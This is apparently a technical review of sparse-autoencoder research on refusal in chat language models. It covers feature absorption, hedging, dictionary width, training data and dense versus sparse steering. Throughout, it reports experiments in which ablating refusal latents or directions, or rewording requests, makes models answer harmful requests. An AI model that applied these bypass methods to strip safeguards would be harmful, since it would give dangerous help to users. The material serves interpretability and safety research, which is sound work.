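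Chanin and colleagues measured how often absorption occurs among words whose first letter the linear classifier got right. They counted a word as a case of absorption when all the main latents for its first letter were inactive and a single other latent dominated the model's answer. In Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the rate rose with width and sparsity. Every SAE they tested, including TopK SAEs, showed some absorption. The measure probably misses many cases, because it ignores words where the main latent is only weakly active or where several latents absorb the letter together.

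Absorption may be unusually severe for spelling, though. Every word has a first letter, so any latent for a single word can absorb the feature for its first letter. Complete absorption requires a narrow concept that never appears without the broad one. Models don't refuse every text about explosives, so only latents for particular kinds of harmful request, not for their topics, could absorb refusal completely.

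### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary has less absorption but more hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that when a concept has no latent of its own, training blends it into the latents of concepts that tend to occur with it. This blending lowers the average reconstruction error, as does the mixing that a low L0 causes, but it happens because the dictionary has too few latents in total.

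In experiments with single-latent SAEs and two artificial features, the latent learned only the more common feature when the two were independent. When the second feature appeared only with the first, the latent took on about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the second tended to be absent if the first was present, the latent took on a negative amount of the second. A stronger L1 penalty prevented mixing only when the features had a weak positive correlation and each could occur alone.

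To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it with and without the additions. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, its decoder vector should change along the new one. They measured this as

$$h = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left( \|P_{\text{new}}\, \delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\, \delta_i\| \right)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two versions of old latent $i$, $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space of the 64 new decoder vectors, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects onto the space of 64 random ones.

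The score was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. Part of what remained may not be hedging, because new latents point in directions that are common in the activations, and any change from further training would probably lie more along those directions than along random ones. But hedging fits one example well, in which a latent added to an SAE of width 8,192 responded to code that links a web page to its style sheet, and the old latent that lost most of this direction responded to an attribute used in such links.

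Hedging could also produce the result of 60 answers out of 100. Consider a dictionary too narrow to have a latent for weapons. Leaving the fraud coordinate aside, fraud requests are $(1, 0)$ and weapons requests are $(1, 1)$. The single latent that rebuilds this mixture with the least average error has a decoder vector of about $(0.811, 0.585)$. Ablating it on a fraud request leaves

$$(1, 0) - 0.811\,(0.811,\, 0.585) \approx (0.34,\, -0.47)$$

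and on a weapons request

$$(1, 1) - 1.396\,(0.811,\, 0.585) \approx (-0.13,\, 0.18)$$

Fraud requests keep 0.34 of refusal, just above the model's threshold of 0.3, so the model still refuses them. With a threshold of 0.5 it would answer all 100. The possible results for this one refusal rule are now:

| Dictionary | Latent ablated | Weapons requests answered | Fraud requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
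| one latent per concept | refusal | 60 | 40 |
| refusal split by topic | refusal of weapons requests | 60 | 0 |
| refusal split by topic | refusal of fraud requests | 0 | 40 |
| refusal absorbed for explosives | general refusal | 50 | 40 |
| no latent for weapons | refusal mixed with weapons | 60 | 0 |

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their narrow inner dictionaries make hedging worse. Chanin and colleagues found that giving each inner dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved classification and one of two ablation measures. Results on the other ablation measure were better with larger weights, and neither absorption nor hedging disappeared.

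### Stitching dictionaries of different widths

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether some dictionary width gives the right list of concepts. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

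To test completeness they developed stitching, which builds a reconstruction from a set $S$ of latents from a smaller SAE and a set $T$ from a larger one:

$$\hat{x} = w\, b_S + (1 - w)\, b_T + \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i + \sum_{j \in T} f_j(x)\, d_j, \qquad w = \frac{|S|}{|S| + |T|}$$

Here $b_S$ and $b_T$ are the two SAEs' decoder offsets. Leask and colleagues added latents from the SAE with 1,536 latents to the one with 768, one at a time. Some latents lowered the reconstruction error, which means they carried information the smaller SAE lacked. Others raised it because the stitched SAE then included the same information twice.

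A latent's highest cosine with any latent in the smaller SAE predicted well whether it would help or do harm. Latents below 0.7 ("novel latents" in the paper) usually helped, and those above 0.7 ("reconstruction latents") usually did harm. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had cosines of about 0.3. On text where it is active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE.

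Reconstruction latents can still replace their counterparts. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents whose cosine similarity was above the threshold, then swapped each linked group as a whole. They moved from 768 latents to 12,288 in stages, adding novel latents and then swapping groups. Both steps lowered the error on average.

If a wider dictionary's weapons latent replaces part of a broad refusal latent, ablating the broad latent already removes that part of refusal. If the weapons latent is instead novel, the narrow dictionary leaves that part of refusal in its reconstruction error. Standard ablation keeps the error, so the model might still refuse weapons requests after a researcher ablates every refusal latent in the narrow dictionary. However, whether a latent counts as novel depends partly on the threshold, which Leask and colleagues lowered to 0.4 for Gemma Scope after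 exploring the data.

### Latents that combine other latents

Wider dictionaries can also combine concepts that narrower ones keep apart. Leask and colleagues give the example of a dataset with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with a single latent. The weapons latent in the refusal example is a combination of this kind.

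To find combinations in a real dictionary, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 and used about four to rebuild each decoder vector. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini was given only descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

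The parts also resembled the latents of a narrower SAE trained directly on activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's decoder vectors with the nearest ones from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that no single width gives canonical units, and their methods can't be used to identify which width suits a given task.

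Their evidence that the smaller SAEs are incomplete is strong, but they did not study very large SAEs, so a much larger one might still be complete. The evidence that latents are not atomic is less clear. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so much of each vector lies outside the parts it found. The shared parts may also come from GPT-2 rather than the SAE. If GPT-2 represents Einstein in a similar direction to other scientists, even a perfect latent for Einstein would contain some of "scientist". Defenders of the recovery view could also reply that combined latents come from the reward for sparsity, which better training might correct.

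Decomposing decoder vectors doesn't show whether the model uses the parts separately. A researcher could test this causally by removing only the refusal part of a latent for refusing weapons requests, then only the weapons part, much as Chanin and colleagues isolated the S direction in the latent for "short".

### Eleven kinds of refusal

A model might also have several refusal mechanisms regardless of how anyone divides its activations. In February 2026, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared dense directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models. The kinds included hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as a person. Each direction came from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 that it should answer. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and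 several were nearly perpendicular.

Steering with any of the directions had almost the same effect on how often Gemma refused. The test used 100 prompts that Gemma should decline and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that it refused half of each group without steering. With steering, it refused 92–100% of the first group and 93–100% of the second, depending on the direction. The style of refusal varied more. For example, directions from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while others produced moral objections or legal disclaimers.

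At these strengths the model refuses nearly everything, so some of the similarity is a ceiling effect. The paper reports the same trade-off at weaker strengths, although directions from the non-safety categories approached the ceiling more slowly.

Removing the directions gave much less uniform results. The table shows the share of previously refused requests that each model stopped refusing:

| Direction removed | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
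|---|---|---|---|
| from one kind of refusal (range over 11) | 0–14.1% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.9–73.5% |
| from a mixture of all 11 kinds | 81.1% | 69.5% | 87.1% |

The difference between steering and ablation fits the 100-request example. Adding either the weapons latent or the fraud latent would make the model refuse, but ablating one would affect refusal only on its own topic.

The gap between the single and mixed directions is surprisingly large. The mixed direction should be close to the average of the 11 directions. If their pairwise cosines were all 0.5, that average would have a cosine of about 0.74 with each. According to the paper, removing the main safety direction also suppresses most safety refusals, but the reported figure for that direction on Gemma is only 1.8%. Different test prompts may explain the conflict.

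The same paper used SAEs on Gemma and Llama to look for features shared among kinds of refusal. For each kind, it selected the ten latents whose activation frequency differed most between refused and answered requests. A few latents were selected for many kinds of refusal, and a larger number for only one or a few. Steering Gemma with the average decoder vector of each set of ten produced refusal rates of 71% to 100% on requests it should decline, while random latents had much weaker effects. The sum of the selected latents' contributions to an activation had an average cosine of 0.85 to 0.97 with the dense direction for the same kind of refusal.

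The paper interprets the 11 directions as different combinations of partly shared latents. This is plausible, but the size of the shared core probably depends on dictionary width. A wider dictionary might split core latents by topic and make refusal look more fragmented, while a narrower one might merge some of the tail into the core. The paper doesn't test this, since it compares layers and kinds of refusal but not widths.

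### Tests of refusal latents across widths

No published study appears to have ablated refusal latents from dictionaries of several widths at the same layer. The claim that width changes a causal finding about refusal is therefore inferred from experiments with spelling tasks and artificial data, and from reconstruction tests.

Some refusal studies have used SAEs of more than one width, but not to measure the effect of width. When Saiyed and colleagues varied the layer and L0, they kept the width at about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-9B and 131,000 for Llama-3.1-8B. In other tests they used a Llama-3.1-8B SAE with about 65,000 latents, but it came from a different release, so comparing it with the larger SAE would not isolate the effect of width. Assogba and colleagues used about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B and 131,000 for their other three models. Smith and colleagues needed about 20 latents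 to detect harmful intent, as one would expect if the dictionary had split that concept among several latents, but they were testing detection and did not compare widths.

Other work suggests that some parts of refusal may split more than others. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, identified latents that causally affect refusal in two chat models and checked them on several sets of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* describes them as finding separate sets of latents for harm and for refusal. Harm latents seem more likely than refusal latents to split by topic, because requests about weapons and fraud share little wording, while refusals of both often open with the same words.

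*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that several latents made up the refusal direction in a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Qwen3-1.7B, but only one accounted for its causal effect, by promoting the word that opens a refusal. The study compared refusals with wrong answers to questions, so its result may not hold for harmful requests. It also used only one dictionary, at one point in the model, with an explained variance of 0.50. A wider dictionary might split that latent's role among several latents.

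The SAEs needed for a direct test already exist. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four layers of each model, the residual stream SAEs have about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 or 1 million latents, with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. The release also includes SAEs for the chat models, and extra random seeds for one combination of width and L0. A researcher could hold the target L0 at 50, ablate refusal latents at all four widths, and compare the differences between widths with those between seeds.

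If splitting is the main effect, ablating the best single latent should prevent fewer refusals as width grows, while ablating all the refusal latents should have about the same effect at every width. With absorption, ablating a latent that looks general would leave a few unexplained refusals. McDougall and colleagues list splitting among the open problems their SAEs might help with, and ask whether Matryoshka training resolves it. They trained their SAEs this way, so those SAEs may show less absorption and more hedging than the original Gemma Scope. Refusal may split less than the 100-request example suggests, since Sarkar and Deka found that the number of influential latents grew far more slowly than width.

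## How training data decides whether a refusal feature is found

Even a wide dictionary may have no refusal latent if its training text contains few refusals. Most SAEs are trained on web pages, which rarely include requests to an assistant for help with something dangerous. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran what seems to be the first controlled test of how training text affects the search for a safety behaviour. The project began with Krzyzanowski's finding that a Gemma Scope SAE needed many latents to represent the refusal direction.

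### Web text and chat logs on the same model

The team trained two ReLU SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small model from Alibaba. They trained one on text from the Pile, a large collection drawn mostly from the web, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of logged conversations with various chatbots. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same hyperparameters. They also put every Pile document into Qwen's chat format, as if a user had typed it, so that the training data for both SAEs included the markers that separate a user's message from the reply.

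Each SAE reconstructed the kind of text it was trained on somewhat better than the other SAE did. On chat logs, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance with 57 active latents per token, and the web-text SAE explained 75% with 75 active latents. On the Pile, the chat SAE explained 74% and the web-text SAE 81%. These figures give no indication that only one of the two SAEs has a good refusal latent.

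The first of three further tests measured how faithfully each SAE reconstructs the refusal direction. Kissane and colleagues computed the direction $r$ from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, using the activation at the last token. They then passed the same activations through the SAE and took the difference between the averages again. The decoder offset cancels, which leaves

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i$$

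The chat SAE's $\hat{r}$ had a much higher cosine with $r$ and a lower relative error.

For the second test, sparsity, they took the $k$ latents with the largest coefficients in this sum, refitted the coefficients by regression, and measured the part of $r$ that was still missing:

$$E_k = \min_{c}\; \frac{\left\|r - \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} c_i\, d_i\right\|^2}{\|r\|^2}$$

With a single latent, $E_1$ is one minus the squared cosine between the latent's decoder vector and $r$. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to outperform one latent from the chat SAE.

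The latents with the largest coefficients also differed in meaning:

| SAE | Latent | Coefficient | Where it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat logs | 25840 | 1.55 | chat markers at the end of a harmful request, before a refusal |
| chat logs | 16770 | 0.92 | the same, often for sexual content |
| chat logs | 11816 | −0.79 | chat markers at the end of a harmless request |
| web text | 9542 | 1.18 | chat markers, often at the end of a reply |
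| web text | 26531 | 0.99 | line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
| web text | 12276 | −0.84 | chat markers at the end of a harmless request |

For the steering test, the team chose the latent in each SAE whose decoder vector had the highest cosine similarity with $r$. They projected that vector out of the model's activations at every layer and token, then gave the model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Removing the chat latent's vector bypassed refusals more often than removing the web-text latent's, and slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself. The team read some answers to check that the model still worked, but left tests of its general ability to future work.

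This shows that the chat dictionary contains a vector that controls refusal, though switching off the latent itself at one layer might have less effect.

### Rare requests and limited latents

The web-text SAE's closest latent to the refusal direction was 25271, which is active on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues interpret this latent as "referring to harm". They interpret the chat SAE's latent 25840 as a cleaner latent for the end of a harmful request. They suggest that harmful text is fairly common on the web but harmful instructions are rare, so an SAE with about 32,000 latents gains little by using a latent for such instructions.

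A simplified case shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that activations at the end of a request are identical except that harmful requests add $r$, and let $p$ be the share of requests that are harmful. Without a latent for $r$, the SAE can do no better than set its offset to the average activation, which leaves a mean squared error of

$$p\,(1-p)\,\|r\|^2$$

A latent along $r$ removes this error. The reduction is $0.25\,\|r\|^2$ if half the requests are harmful, but only about $0.0001\,\|r\|^2$, or 2,500 times less, if one in 10,000 is. In that case, the latent will probably represent something else after training.

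The table fits this account. Both SAEs have a latent for the end of a harmless request, with similar coefficients. Nearly all the Pile documents ended like harmless requests once they were in chat format, so the web-text SAE had plenty of examples of the harmless side of the contrast.

But Kissane and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition. They did not vary the share of harmful requests while keeping the rest of the text the same, and chat logs differ from the Pile in many other ways. They found that an SAE trained only on the users' messages, about 100 million tokens, also beat the web-text SAE on many of the tests. So the SAE's training text does not need to include refusals, only the requests that lead to them.

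A wider SAE is the other possible remedy. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on 136 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text, then applied it to chat versions of GPT-4o.

### Whether the text matters more than the model

Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the base version of the same Qwen model, again one on the Pile and one on chat logs. They tested both against the chat model's refusal direction. The base-model SAE trained on chat logs reconstructed this direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, and it had a latent closer to the direction. For this task, the training text mattered more than whether the model was the base or chat version.

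Qwen may be an unusually favourable case. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on six base models and then applied them to chat logs and to the models' chat versions. Changing the text raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and changing the model as well added another 2–3%, so the text again mattered more than the model. But neither change made much difference for the two Qwen models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's base training. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), a Qwen base model refused 97.5% of 200 harmful requests before any chat training, compared with 47.5% for a Llama base model and 29.5% for a Ministral one. If Kissane and colleagues' base model behaved similarly, it already had much of the refusal behaviour they were looking for. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer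 across base and finetuned language models?* also found that transfer depends on the model and on the fine-tuning.

Kissane and colleagues note that they studied one very small chat model, used only ReLU SAEs, and trained a single SAE for each combination of model and text, without varying the seed or the sparsity penalty. Chance could explain part of the difference, since two SAEs trained on identical data may share fewer than half their latents. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because the gap was large and the base-model SAE trained on chat logs also did better than the web-text SAE.

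### A web-text dictionary that can still control refusal

Galichin and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a different model and type of SAE. They trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents on 2 billion tokens of web text, using the base version of Gemma-2-2B. They looked for the latents whose activation in the chat model rose most on harmful instructions and combined the latents' decoder vectors to approximate the refusal direction.

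The latents approximated the refusal direction poorly. One latent had a cosine of 0.10 with it, a combination of 8 had 0.30, and a combination of 64 had 0.51. Yet projecting out the combination of 64 lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as projecting out the refusal direction did. Adding the combination made the model refuse about half of harmless requests.

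So this web-text dictionary contained what was needed to control refusal, but spread it over dozens of latents, much as dictionary B spreads it over two. The test didn't include a matching SAE trained on chat logs, so it doesn't show how much chat data would have helped.

The result is also a reason to doubt the first two tests of Kissane and colleagues. A vector with a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the squared length of the refusal direction, yet removing it ended most refusals. The rest of the direction may reflect other differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as their subject matter. If so, a dictionary could reconstruct the direction more faithfully without containing a better cause of refusal, so the steering test is the most informative of the three.

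Training a sparse autoencoder on general text can also produce refusal latents that respond to style. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the latents that best separated refusals from wrong answers responded to hedging, official language, polite phrasing and apology. That comparison was always likely to favor latents for how a refusal is worded over latents for the harmfulness of a request.

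### Separate latents for harm and for refusal

The contrast between "harm is mentioned" and "a harmful request has ended" came from comparing two dictionaries. Yeo and colleagues looked for a similar distinction within a single dictionary. They studied the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, respectively. Both are families of sparse autoencoders trained on base-model activations.

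At each layer, the researchers took the ten latents whose decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction. They used gradients to estimate how much each latent affected the model's choice between "I", which usually opens a refusal, and the first word of an answer. For each prompt, they kept the 20 latents with the largest estimated effects. Multiplying these latents' activations by a negative number got the models to comply with harmful requests. Choosing latents by cosine similarity alone worked on Llama but failed on Gemma.

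To separate harm from refusal, Yeo and colleagues repeated the search on each of seven categories of harmful request. They called the latents found in every category refusal latents (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) and the rest harm latents. Reversing the refusal latents while holding the harm latents fixed produced far more harmful answers than reversing the harm latents while holding the refusal latents fixed, even when the harm latents came from the same category as the request.

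They then reversed the harm latents and measured the refusal latents at the chat markers that end the prompt, where refusal latents are most active.

| | Fall in refusal latents, harm latents reversed | Fall in refusal latents, random latents reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 19% |

The random set was a strict control because it was 100 times larger than the harm set. Yeo and colleagues conclude that harm latents help activate refusal latents, which then cause the refusal. Results from disguised requests also support this. When rewording a harmful request got Gemma to comply, its refusal latents were 73% weaker than for the plain version, but only 18% weaker when the rewording failed.

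Under this definition, a latent for harmful requests of any kind would count as a refusal latent, even though it represents harm, because it would appear in all seven categories. The search also considered only latents close to the refusal direction, so it would miss representations of harm that point in other directions.

The main experiments use one SAE family for each model, so they do not test whether the separation between harm and refusal latents holds with a different dictionary. The results were similar on two models with different SAE families, which is encouraging. But the harm latents had little effect by themselves in Llama and more in Gemma, and either the models or the SAEs could explain this difference. Width could also matter, because if a wider dictionary split a general refusal latent by topic, its parts would no longer appear in every category, and the same procedure would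 label them as harm latents. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also found shared and category-specific latents in pretrained SAEs, but it did not repeat the test of whether harm latents activate refusal latents.

Yeo and colleagues found that not all of their selected latents were easy to interpret, and recommended training SAEs on chat-model activations. Their results also show that SAEs trained on base models can contain latents that control refusal, at least when researchers search for groups of latents.

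### Training on conversations

Smith and colleagues had reason to doubt their own SAEs because the chat versions in the original Gemma Scope were trained on the chat model's activations on pretraining documents presented as user messages, as in Kissane and colleagues' web-text SAE. Smith and colleagues therefore tried training new SAEs entirely on conversations that included the model's replies, and also fine-tuning the existing SAEs on such conversations. Both methods improved the detection of harmful intent by about the same amount, so they recommend fine-tuning, which takes less compute.

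According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE trained on a pretrained Gemma 3 model also has a version fine-tuned for the chat model. Google DeepMind (2025) lists refusal mechanisms and jailbreaks among the behaviours these chat tools can help researchers analyse. Another option is to train one SAE on both the pretrained and chat versions of a model. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, an SAE trained this way reconstructed the chat model's activations as well as one trained only on the chat model.

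How conversations are divided during training may also matter. Trainers usually join documents and cut the text into blocks of equal length, so a conversation may follow unrelated text or start halfway through. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, fed each conversation to the model separately. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 21.1% of the resulting latents counted as high quality in their interpretability test, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two methods that used blocks. Each SAE was trained on only about 41 million tokens, so the gap might shrink with more training. This is relevant to refusal because refusal latents are often active at the end of a request, and a cut there could separate the end-of-request marker from the request that gives it meaning.

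SAE latents that are easier to interpret are not always better for interventions. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on a random sample of activations with SAEs trained on a sample chosen to be as varied as possible. The SAEs trained on the varied sample had latents with more accurate descriptions in 79% of matched comparisons, but those trained on the random sample generally did better on three tests that intervene on latents.

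### Training on the model's own text

Text written by people may contain things the model never learned to represent well. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that training on such text makes SAEs unreliable, so they had each model generate the text used to train its SAE. They prompted the model with only the token that marks the start of a document and collected about 100 million tokens for most models.

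On Pythia-2.8B, a base model, SAEs trained on text the model generated itself shared 29% of their latents across two seeds, compared with 13% to 22% for SAEs trained on three sets of instructions and answers. On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, two of the three instruction sets did as well as self-generated text. Ordinary web text did at least as well as self-generated text in most comparisons. Across five other models, SAEs trained on the Pile always shared more latents between seeds than SAEs trained on self-generated text, though sometimes only slightly. In five of seven models, training on self-generated text did reduce the number of latents that were often active on random strings of tokens.

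These results raise a question about Kissane and colleagues' base-model comparison, because an SAE trained on a base model's activations on chat logs might find a good refusal latent with one seed and miss it with another, and they trained only one such SAE. Training on text the model generates itself might not help, because a model that starts from an empty document will seldom write a user's dangerous request. For refusal, it seems more useful to give the model real requests and let it write the replies, which Kissane and colleagues suggest trying. The chat logs they used instead contained replies from many other models.

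### Adding examples of a rare danger

Researchers can also add text about one subject to an ordinary training mixture. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to find latents specific to biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even an SAE with 34 million latents had few of them, and the most relevant concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons, the SAE learned narrower latents, including one for modifying pathogens.

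Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether such SAEs help to detect harmful biology requests in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Adding biology text to the SAE's training data improved the classifiers on every test set except the one written by humans. On requests that were translated into other languages or encoded, a classifier using latents from an SAE trained on data that was 90% biology text scored 0.96, compared with 0.90 for one using raw activations (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

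They also found a latent that responded to instructions about academic formatting but that the classifier used as a sign of harmlessness. Such instructions happened to occur mostly in harmless requests in the synthetic data. When similar instructions were added to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier labeled almost all of them harmless. A classifier trained on raw activations made the same mistake, so the problem came from the training examples and would have affected any method. These preliminary results concern detection, not what causes the model to refuse.

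### Whether chosen data builds in the answer

It is less surprising that an SAE learns a latent for harmful requests if researchers fill its training text with them. In the simplified case above, a latent along $r$ reduces the loss most when half the requests are harmful. That latent also points along the dense refusal direction, so an SAE trained on such a mixture might only rediscover that direction, with the researchers' choice of prompts replacing the labels.

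*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) trained an SAE for a 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model on 134,218 prompts, exactly half of them harmful. The researchers then selected 25 latents that were more active on harmful prompts and 50 that were more active on harmless ones. These latents may be useful for studying refusal, but because the training data was half harmful, the SAE's separation of the two kinds of prompt is little evidence of how prominent that distinction is in the model's ordinary use.

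The choice of training text can't create a causal effect, though. Training an SAE doesn't change the language model, and removing most vectors from the model's activations doesn't stop it refusing. If projecting out a latent's vector ends refusal on new prompts, with suitable controls, the finding holds whatever text produced the vector. In this sense, better data does repair the dictionary. Claims that refusal is a single unit in the model, or that it is separate from harm, are less secure because the mix of training text affects how the dictionary divides the activations.

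There is limited evidence that choosing the training data distorts results. Kissane and colleagues used ordinary chat logs that had not been selected for harmful requests. Smith and colleagues added their harmful-intent classifiers' training prompts to the SAE's training text, repeating them various numbers of times. This made no significant difference to detection on unfamiliar prompts, although their measurements were noisy. The exception that Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found for human-written prompts is a reason for more caution, since it suggests that the benefits of synthetic data may be partly confined to similar data.

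Very narrow training text could cause a different problem by splitting refusal further. A commenter replying on the post by Kissane and colleagues guessed that an SAE with few concepts to learn would use its spare latents for niche combinations. Training a smaller SAE might prevent this.

To test whether the training data builds in the result, researchers could remove every request about fraud from the chat logs, train several SAEs with different seeds, and pick a refusal latent from each using only the remaining topics. If switching off that latent also made the model answer requests about fraud, the latent would represent something more general than the SAE's training examples. Researchers could also keep the SAE's width fixed and raise the share of harmful requests in steps from one in 10,000 to one in two. They would record the share at which a single refusal latent first appears and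 whether its causal effect stays the same as the share rises further. To separate refusal from harm, the test prompts would need to include harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

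## Whether sparse features control refusal better than other directions

A refusal latent is worth using for control only if it works better than a dense direction, which takes far less work to compute. Supporters of SAEs expect it to, because changing a latent that captures a single concept should disturb little else. If they are right, an SAE's seed, sparsity, width and training text all matter for controlling refusal in practice; otherwise, someone who only wants control can use a dense direction and ignore those choices.

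*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering models in general on a common benchmark and found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Luo and colleagues (July 2026) made the most careful comparison for refusal. They weakened refusal in four chat models, measured how much each method achieved for a given amount of change, and found that the result depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the dense method.

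### Matching the two methods

A strong intervention nearly always looks more effective than a weak one, and a weak one looks gentler. A comparison therefore has to hold something fixed. One option is to fix behaviour, by choosing settings at which both methods produce the same rate of harmful answers, and then compare the damage to the model's other abilities. Another is to fix the size of the change to the activations and compare behaviour. Luo and colleagues did both, measuring size relative to the activation:

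$$\rho = \frac{\|x' - x\|}{\|x\|}$$

On Gemma-2-9B, neither the SAE method nor the dense method was clearly better when the two were compared at the same rate of harmful answers. At a moderate rate, the SAE method scored slightly higher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At a higher rate, it scored 2 points lower on MMLU and nearly 5 points lower on GSM8K.

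Matching on size is harder because two interventions of equal total size can act in different places. The usual dense method changes every layer, while a typical SAE ablation changes only one, so at equal total size the dense method makes a smaller change at each layer. They can also act in different subspaces, because the SAE ablation can only remove combinations of the chosen decoder vectors.

The earlier example with dictionary B shows why the layer matters. The model refuses when the first coordinate is above 1, and a harmful request produces $(4, 1)$. Switching off B1 moves the activation by 3.33 and leaves $(1.33, -1)$, so the model still refuses. The dense method moves the activation the same distance straight along the refusal direction, which leaves $(0.67, 1)$, and the model answers. But if the dense method makes half of that move at layers that don't affect refusal, it leaves $(2.33,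 1)$, and switching off B1 looks more efficient.

If refusal depended on a single direction in the model's activations, no change of a given size would reduce refusal more than one along that direction. In a fair comparison, a sparse intervention could then reduce refusal more than the dense direction only if the dense direction differed slightly from the one the model uses, or if the SAE latents concentrated their changes on the tokens where they matter most. Such a result would therefore be evidence for at least one of these explanations.

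### A reversal on Gemma-2-9B

Luo and colleagues compared the SAE with three dense methods. One steered at every layer. Another steered only at the SAE's layer. The last also steered at that layer, but only along the part of the refusal direction that lies in the space spanned by the ablated latents' decoder vectors. Each entry below is the SAE's rate of harmful, coherent answers minus the dense method's:

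| Size of change | Against dense at all layers | Against dense at the same layer | Against dense in the same layer and subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.15 | +0.094 | −0.034 | −0.006 |
| about 0.20 | +0.104 | −0.058 | −0.037 |
| about 0.30 | +0.066 | −0.286 | −0.204 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one of −0.006. With the layer matched, the dense direction controls refusal more efficiently than the sparse latents at every size. Running only the usual comparison, without matching the layer, would lead to the opposite conclusion. At the largest size, the model gave harmful answers to 21% of the requests when steered with the SAE and 50% when steered with the dense direction at the same layer. SAE steering also lowered the model's GSM8K score by 12 points more.

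Changing the baseline changed the result by 0.35 at that size, with the same model and SAE. There is no comparable figure for refusal from the seed or width experiments, but this difference is large enough that a study of SAE design would need to fix its dense baseline before drawing conclusions.

The match is still imperfect, because same-layer steering makes an equally large relative change on every token, whereas ablation changes a token only if some of the chosen latents are active on it. Luo and colleagues also tested only one SAE in this comparison, with a width of 16,384. Another SAE might do better, so we can't tell from their results how much of the deficit comes from this one.

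### Larger advantages against a weaker baseline

The SAE's advantage looked much greater on two other models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that got harmful answers was 30 to 38 percentage points higher with SAE steering than with dense steering of the same size. On Gemma-2-27B, the share was 75% with SAE steering and 43% with the best dense setting. For both models, Luo and colleagues compared SAE steering only with dense steering at all layers, the baseline whose result reversed on Gemma-2-9B.

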